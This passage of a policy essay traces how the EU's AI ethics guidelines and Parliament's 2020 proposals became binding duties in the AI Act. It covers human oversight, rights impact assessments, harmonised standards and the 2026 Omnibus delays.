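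Supporters saw the certificate mainly as an incentive. The European Parliament argued that it would encourage "ethics by design" throughout the supply chain, and suggested that public bodies could require it when buying high-risk AI. That would give companies a commercial reason to seek certification, which is probably a better argument for the scheme than its ethical content. It would also partly make up for the lack of fines, at least for firms that sell to governments.

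### Small firms and self-regulation

A start-up with a high-risk product would face the same assessments and documentation as a multinational. To address this, Parliament proposed limiting the heavier duties to high-risk systems and reusing existing tools, such as the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires in some cases. National authorities would also have to give small firms guidance and support. In the explanatory statement, the drafters promise "regulatory simplicity" and no heavy bureaucracy. Neither the measures nor this promise includes an estimate of what an assessment would cost a company with ten employees.

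Evas instead replies that voluntary ethics may not favour small firms either. The private sector had issued almost half of the world's AI ethics guidelines, and Evas worries that a few large corporations could shape the debate to their advantage. A single EU law would at least give small firms the same rules in every member state.

The drafters answer supporters of industry self-regulation by arguing that public institutions have aims beyond profit, such as preventing discrimination and protecting the environment. Some critics thought Parliament was too soft. In *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2012(INL)*, the Irish MEP proposed stating that truly ethical AI would inevitably conflict with companies' pursuit of profit, and that an ethical framework was no substitute for binding regulation. The resolution partly meets this objection because it calls for legal obligations as well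 as principles. It is less clear whether those obligations would have been binding in practice, given the lack of penalties.

### The €294.9 billion estimate

According to Evas's study for the Parliament, common EU action on AI ethics could add up to €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030.

The consultancy Ecorys produced the estimate with a computable general equilibrium model, which divides the economy into sectors and calculates how a change in one affects the others. The researchers needed to know how an ethics framework would change investment, productivity, demand for products, and labour supply and demand. Few data existed, so they surveyed experts with the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds. Forty-three experts agreed to take part, and 38 completed the first round in full. The researchers then used the model to turn the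 experts' judgements into figures for GDP and jobs.

The researchers compared two kinds of EU action with doing nothing:

| | Uniform approach (regulation) | Coordinated approach (directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional GDP by 2030 | €221.8 billion | €294.9 billion |
| Increase in GDP over the baseline | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Additional jobs by 2030 | 3.3 million | 4.6 million |

The headline number therefore applies to a directive, while Parliament was asking for a regulation. The researchers modelled a law that makes the HLEG's ethical framework binding, not Parliament's draft, so their scenarios leave out the certificate and the particular duties described above.

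The gains are expected mainly because ethical rules would make people more willing to accept AI, so businesses would use more of it. This is plausible, but some of the results are hard to believe. Under the coordinated approach, for instance, employment in construction rises by 9.3%, more than in any other sector. Evas calls the results "initial, indicative" and acknowledges that there was no established method for this kind of estimate and no agreed definition of AI. I would put very little weight on the exact figures.

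The study's case for a regulation is stronger on the points that the researchers did not try to put a monetary value on. Evas rates the uniform approach above the coordinated one for legal certainty, because companies could follow one set of rules across the single market. Evas also rates it higher for spreading European values abroad.

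## How the ethical requirements reappear in the AI Act

The Commission answered Parliament's request in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act. It left out the ethics certificate but based the requirements for high-risk systems on the HLEG's work, and most of those requirements are in the final law. The duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use the system in their work.

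### From requirements to articles

The Act has two kinds of high-risk system. Some are products such as medical devices and lifts, or safety parts of such products, that already need safety checks under other EU laws. The others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control (Smuha, 2025, *The European Union's AI Act*).

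| HLEG requirement | Main binding articles | Who has the duty | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (human oversight) | Providers of high-risk systems | Oversight of other systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management); 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same measures for other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (data governance) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same measures for other systems, though the GDPR still applies |
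| Transparency | 11 (technical documentation); 12 (logging); 13 (information for deployers); 50 (disclosure to the public) | Providers of high-risk systems; for Article 50, providers and deployers of chatbots, deepfakes and some biometric systems | Documentation and logs for other systems |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias); 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | Providers of high-risk systems; for Article 27, some deployers | Diverse teams and stakeholder participation |
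| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct equivalent | Nobody in particular | Nearly all of it |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management); 27 | Providers of high-risk systems; for Article 27, some deployers | Independent audits of most systems |

Of these articles, only Article 50 applies already. The others start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 9 comes closest to the HLEG's procedure for trade-offs. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures to reduce them, test the system before putting it on the market, and judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Smuha doubts that providers should make this judgement, since the people who would suffer the harm may see it very differently.

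Transparency changed more than the table shows. The HLEG wanted developers to explain decisions to the people affected, whereas Article 13 is about telling deployers what a system is for and what its limits are. The public gets information mainly under Article 50. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that machines can detect.

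Researchers disagree about how much of the framework the AI Act kept. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, call the high-risk duties "closely aligned" with the HLEG's requirements. Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia (2024), in *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework*, call the final draft's focus on trustworthy AI "suboptimal". They searched the draft for the Guidelines' vocabulary and found terms related to robustness and safety 101 times in the articles, terms related to society and the environment five times, and "human autonomy" nowhere.

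Word counts are a crude measure, since a law can protect autonomy without using the word. These counts are also not wholly reliable, because Göksal and colleagues report no use of "explainability", but the word is in recital 27 of the adopted Act. Their low figure for society and the environment, however, fits the nearly empty row in the table.

Article 95 covers much of what did not become binding. The member states and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps supervise the Act, must encourage voluntary codes of conduct. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, some codes would extend the high-risk requirements to other systems. Others would apply to any AI system and may cover elements of the Ethics Guidelines, energy efficiency, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. The codes should have clear objectives and performance indicators, which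 ALTAI lacks. Within two years of the Act's entry into application, and every three years after that, the Commission will assess how well the codes work, according to the law firm CMS.

### The Guidelines in the recitals

The lawmakers explain the status of the Guidelines mainly in recitals 7 and 27. In recital 7, they write that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. In recital 27, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, they define "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are the HLEG's seven requirements, renamed as principles, and the list does not include the HLEG's own four principles.

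According to recital 27, developers should apply the seven principles in the design and use of AI models "when possible", and the voluntary codes should build on them. The lawmakers also encourage standards bodies to take the principles into account. None of this affects the Act's binding requirements, but a court could use the recital to decide, for example, what it means for people to oversee a system "effectively".

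Parliament had wanted to go further, and its negotiating position of June 2023 added an Article 4a with general principles for all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. The article would have required everyone covered by the law to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, which matched the HLEG's requirements but left out accountability.

The draft article was weaker than it looked, because providers of high-risk systems would have satisfied it by meeting the ordinary high-risk requirements, and Parliament specified that it created no new obligations for AI systems in general. It was dropped in the negotiations, which ended in an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to europeansources.info. The closest text in the final Act is recital 27, whose list again includes accountability. The Act's current Article 4a is an unrelated provision on using sensitive personal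 data to detect bias, added by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026.

### Human oversight of software that ranks job applicants

How ethical requirements became law is easiest to see in a single example, such as who oversees software that ranks job applicants.

The requirement of human agency and oversight is based on the principle of respect for human autonomy. Job applicants should keep control over their own lives, and work is a large part of most people's lives, so a person must be able to step in. In ALTAI, this requirement becomes a set of questions for the development team, such as whether it has procedures to prevent users from relying too heavily on the system, and whether it has provided a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. The team could still sell the software if it answered no to both. Parliament's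 2020 draft would have made "full" oversight compulsory for recruitment software, but did not define what "full" oversight meant.

Article 14 is more exact. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the software in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
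- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the ranking correctly
- disregard or reverse the ranking in any particular case
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

Both ALTAI questions are recognisable here. Article 26 also requires the employer to assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

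This software would clearly be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can exempt a listed system it judges to pose no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as software that scores applicants normally does.

Article 14 does not require anybody to read every application. If 400 people apply and the recruiter looks only at the 20 ranked highest, nobody may read the other 380, even though the recruiter could have overruled the ranking. The GDPR separately limits decisions made by machines alone. But Article 14 mainly gives control to the recruiter, while the principle of autonomy was at least as much about the applicant.

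### Who has to assess the effects on rights

Nikolinakos and colleagues wrote in their 2025 guide that the Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. That description is closer to what Parliament asked for in 2023 than to what lawmakers adopted.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires only some deployers of the systems listed in Annex III to assess their impact on fundamental rights. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt.

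A city council that ranks job applicants with software must therefore do an assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software need not, although the risk to applicants is much the same. The guide's sentence is one item in a short list of Greek and EU laws, so some simplification is understandable, but a company that relied on it could prepare an assessment that the law does not require.

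The council would have to describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often. It would also have to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer, and explain its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. Nikolinakos and colleagues note that a 2022 Greek law already requires public bodies to assess the impact of their algorithms, so a Greek council may have to do two assessments.

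### Three questions from Nikolinakos's headings

In one heading of his chapter on the draft Act, Nikolinakos asks about environmental and societal impacts and the principle of beneficence. The final Act still limits the high-risk category to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and none of the eight areas in Annex III covers the environment. But lawmakers listed environmental protection among the Charter rights in the Act's statement of purpose, so a lawyer could argue that serious environmental damage counts as harm to a right.

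The concrete provisions are limited. The Commission must ask standards bodies for ways to reduce high-risk systems' use of energy and other resources, and most providers of general-purpose models must document their models' energy consumption. The SDI Alliance, which works on sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of duties for AI companies "meager". No article contains a general duty to do good, though the lawmakers write in recital 27 that AI should be developed and used "in a way to benefit all human beings". They left out the HLEG's word "ideally", but this makes little difference because the principles listed there are non-binding.

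Another heading covers predictive policing, which the final Act bans only in part. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A system that bases its predictions only partly on profiling is high-risk but legal.

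Software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries appears to fall outside both rules. The ban covers predictions about individuals, and the police uses listed in Annex III all concern people or evidence. The lawmakers went further than the HLEG, which had taken no position on predictive policing, but they did not address a large part of the subject.

Under a third heading, Nikolinakos asks whether people can complain directly to the authorities. As the Council had proposed, Article 85 of the final Act lets any person or company complain to the market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. These rights are a real change from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which, as Smuha points out, gave none to people affected by AI.

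A complaint does not bring compensation, though, and the Act has no general right to redress like the one in Parliament's 2020 draft. Other public bodies can help, and the 2025 guide lists four in Greece that protect fundamental rights, including the data protection authority and the Ombudsman. Since the Omnibus, such bodies have been able to request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

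### Does compliance require an ethical test?

Poe, in *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?*, criticised the proposed Act for leaving the relationship between law and ethics unclear. Poe uses Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which shapes the law, and soft ethics, which covers what people should do beyond the law. People satisfy hard ethics by obeying the resulting law. The HLEG presented its Guidelines as soft ethics, and the Commission then based binding requirements on them. A provider might therefore wonder whether it has to do more than fundamental rights law requires.

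It is also unclear what doing "more" than the law requires would mean, because courts often have to balance one right against another. To check a hiring tool for ethnic bias, for example, a company may need data on applicants' ethnicity. If it collects that data to go beyond its legal duties on fairness, it could fall short of its legal duties on privacy.

The lawmakers call the ethical principles non-binding in recital 27 of the final text, and no article contains a separate ethical test. An ethicist's objection to a product therefore does not affect whether its provider meets the high-risk requirements.

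Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, defend a larger role for ethics. They argue that the principles help people interpret and apply the Act, and that companies that only want to avoid penalties may appear compliant while missing real harms. They write on behalf of the Z-Inspection initiative, which has its own method of ethical assessment, and concede that there is little evidence on how such assessments affect long-term performance or public trust.

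Their argument raises part of Poe's worry again. If ethics helps determine which risks are "acceptable", two assessors with different values may reach different legal conclusions. But any vague legal term has this problem, and it would probably be worse without an agreed list of principles to consult.

### Rights as product safety

Smuha's criticism is harder to answer. She coordinated the HLEG and defended its Guidelines, but she now doubts that the Act will protect people as well as promised, largely because it treats AI like a consumer product.

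Like EU rules on goods such as toys, the Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical details to private standards bodies. At the Commission's request, these bodies write harmonised standards, which the EU then lists in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The maker of the applicant-ranking software could check its own work against the standard, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and start selling. Among the systems in Annex III, only certain biometric ones need an outside check first.

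Smuha argues that rights do not fit this method. An engineer can measure how much lead is in a toy, but whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully depends on context and on the employer's reasons. The experts at the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC come mainly from engineering and computer science, and large companies can afford to take part more easily than civil society groups. The bodies' rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", which work better for accuracy than for dignity.

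As evidence against self-assessment, she cites a study by Larson and Jordan, who found that toy recalls were nine to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the US, where independent testers certify them. The finding is suggestive, but the number of recalls also depends on how hard regulators look for faults.

Her other example is the PIP scandal, in which about 40,000 women in France received breast implants filled with industrial silicone. A German certifier had approved the manufacturer's quality system without having to inspect the implants. Outside certification failed here, so the case also counts against the idea that Parliament's ethics certificate would have solved the problem.

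Defenders of the Act can reply that the standards are optional and the presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can investigate a system and order it off the market, and a rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law or the GDPR. Smuha also objects that people have to pay to read the standards. That objection has been weaker since March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards for toys.

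The defence works well for logging, documentation and accuracy, which are technical matters. It works less well for Article 9, under which somebody has to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because a technical committee seems poorly suited to deciding that.

### The position in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 27. For systems in Annex III, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

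The main reason was that the standards were late. According to the SDI Alliance, the Commission had requested them in May 2023, many months before the Act was final. In July 2026, the European Union still described both the standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules as delayed. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of support such as standards, but the lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready. The Commission could then adopt "common specifications", which give companies the same presumption of compliance as the standards would. Otherwise, each provider would have to interpret the articles for itself.

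Products already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches its applicant-ranking software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14.

The Omnibus also lightened some duties. Providers and deployers now have to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the assessment that Article 27 requires. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Smuha had already warned that the questionnaire and automated tool planned for Article 27 could turn the assessment into box-ticking.

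The lawmakers went further than before in one area by banning AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They justified the ban partly on the grounds of victims' dignity and personal autonomy. It has applied since 2 December 2026. The duty to mark AI-generated content has covered older systems since the same date, after a four-month transition.

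Smuha had expected the first evidence of the Act's effectiveness at the end of 2026, but there will be none before 2028 for the high-risk requirements, which contain most of what the HLEG proposed.
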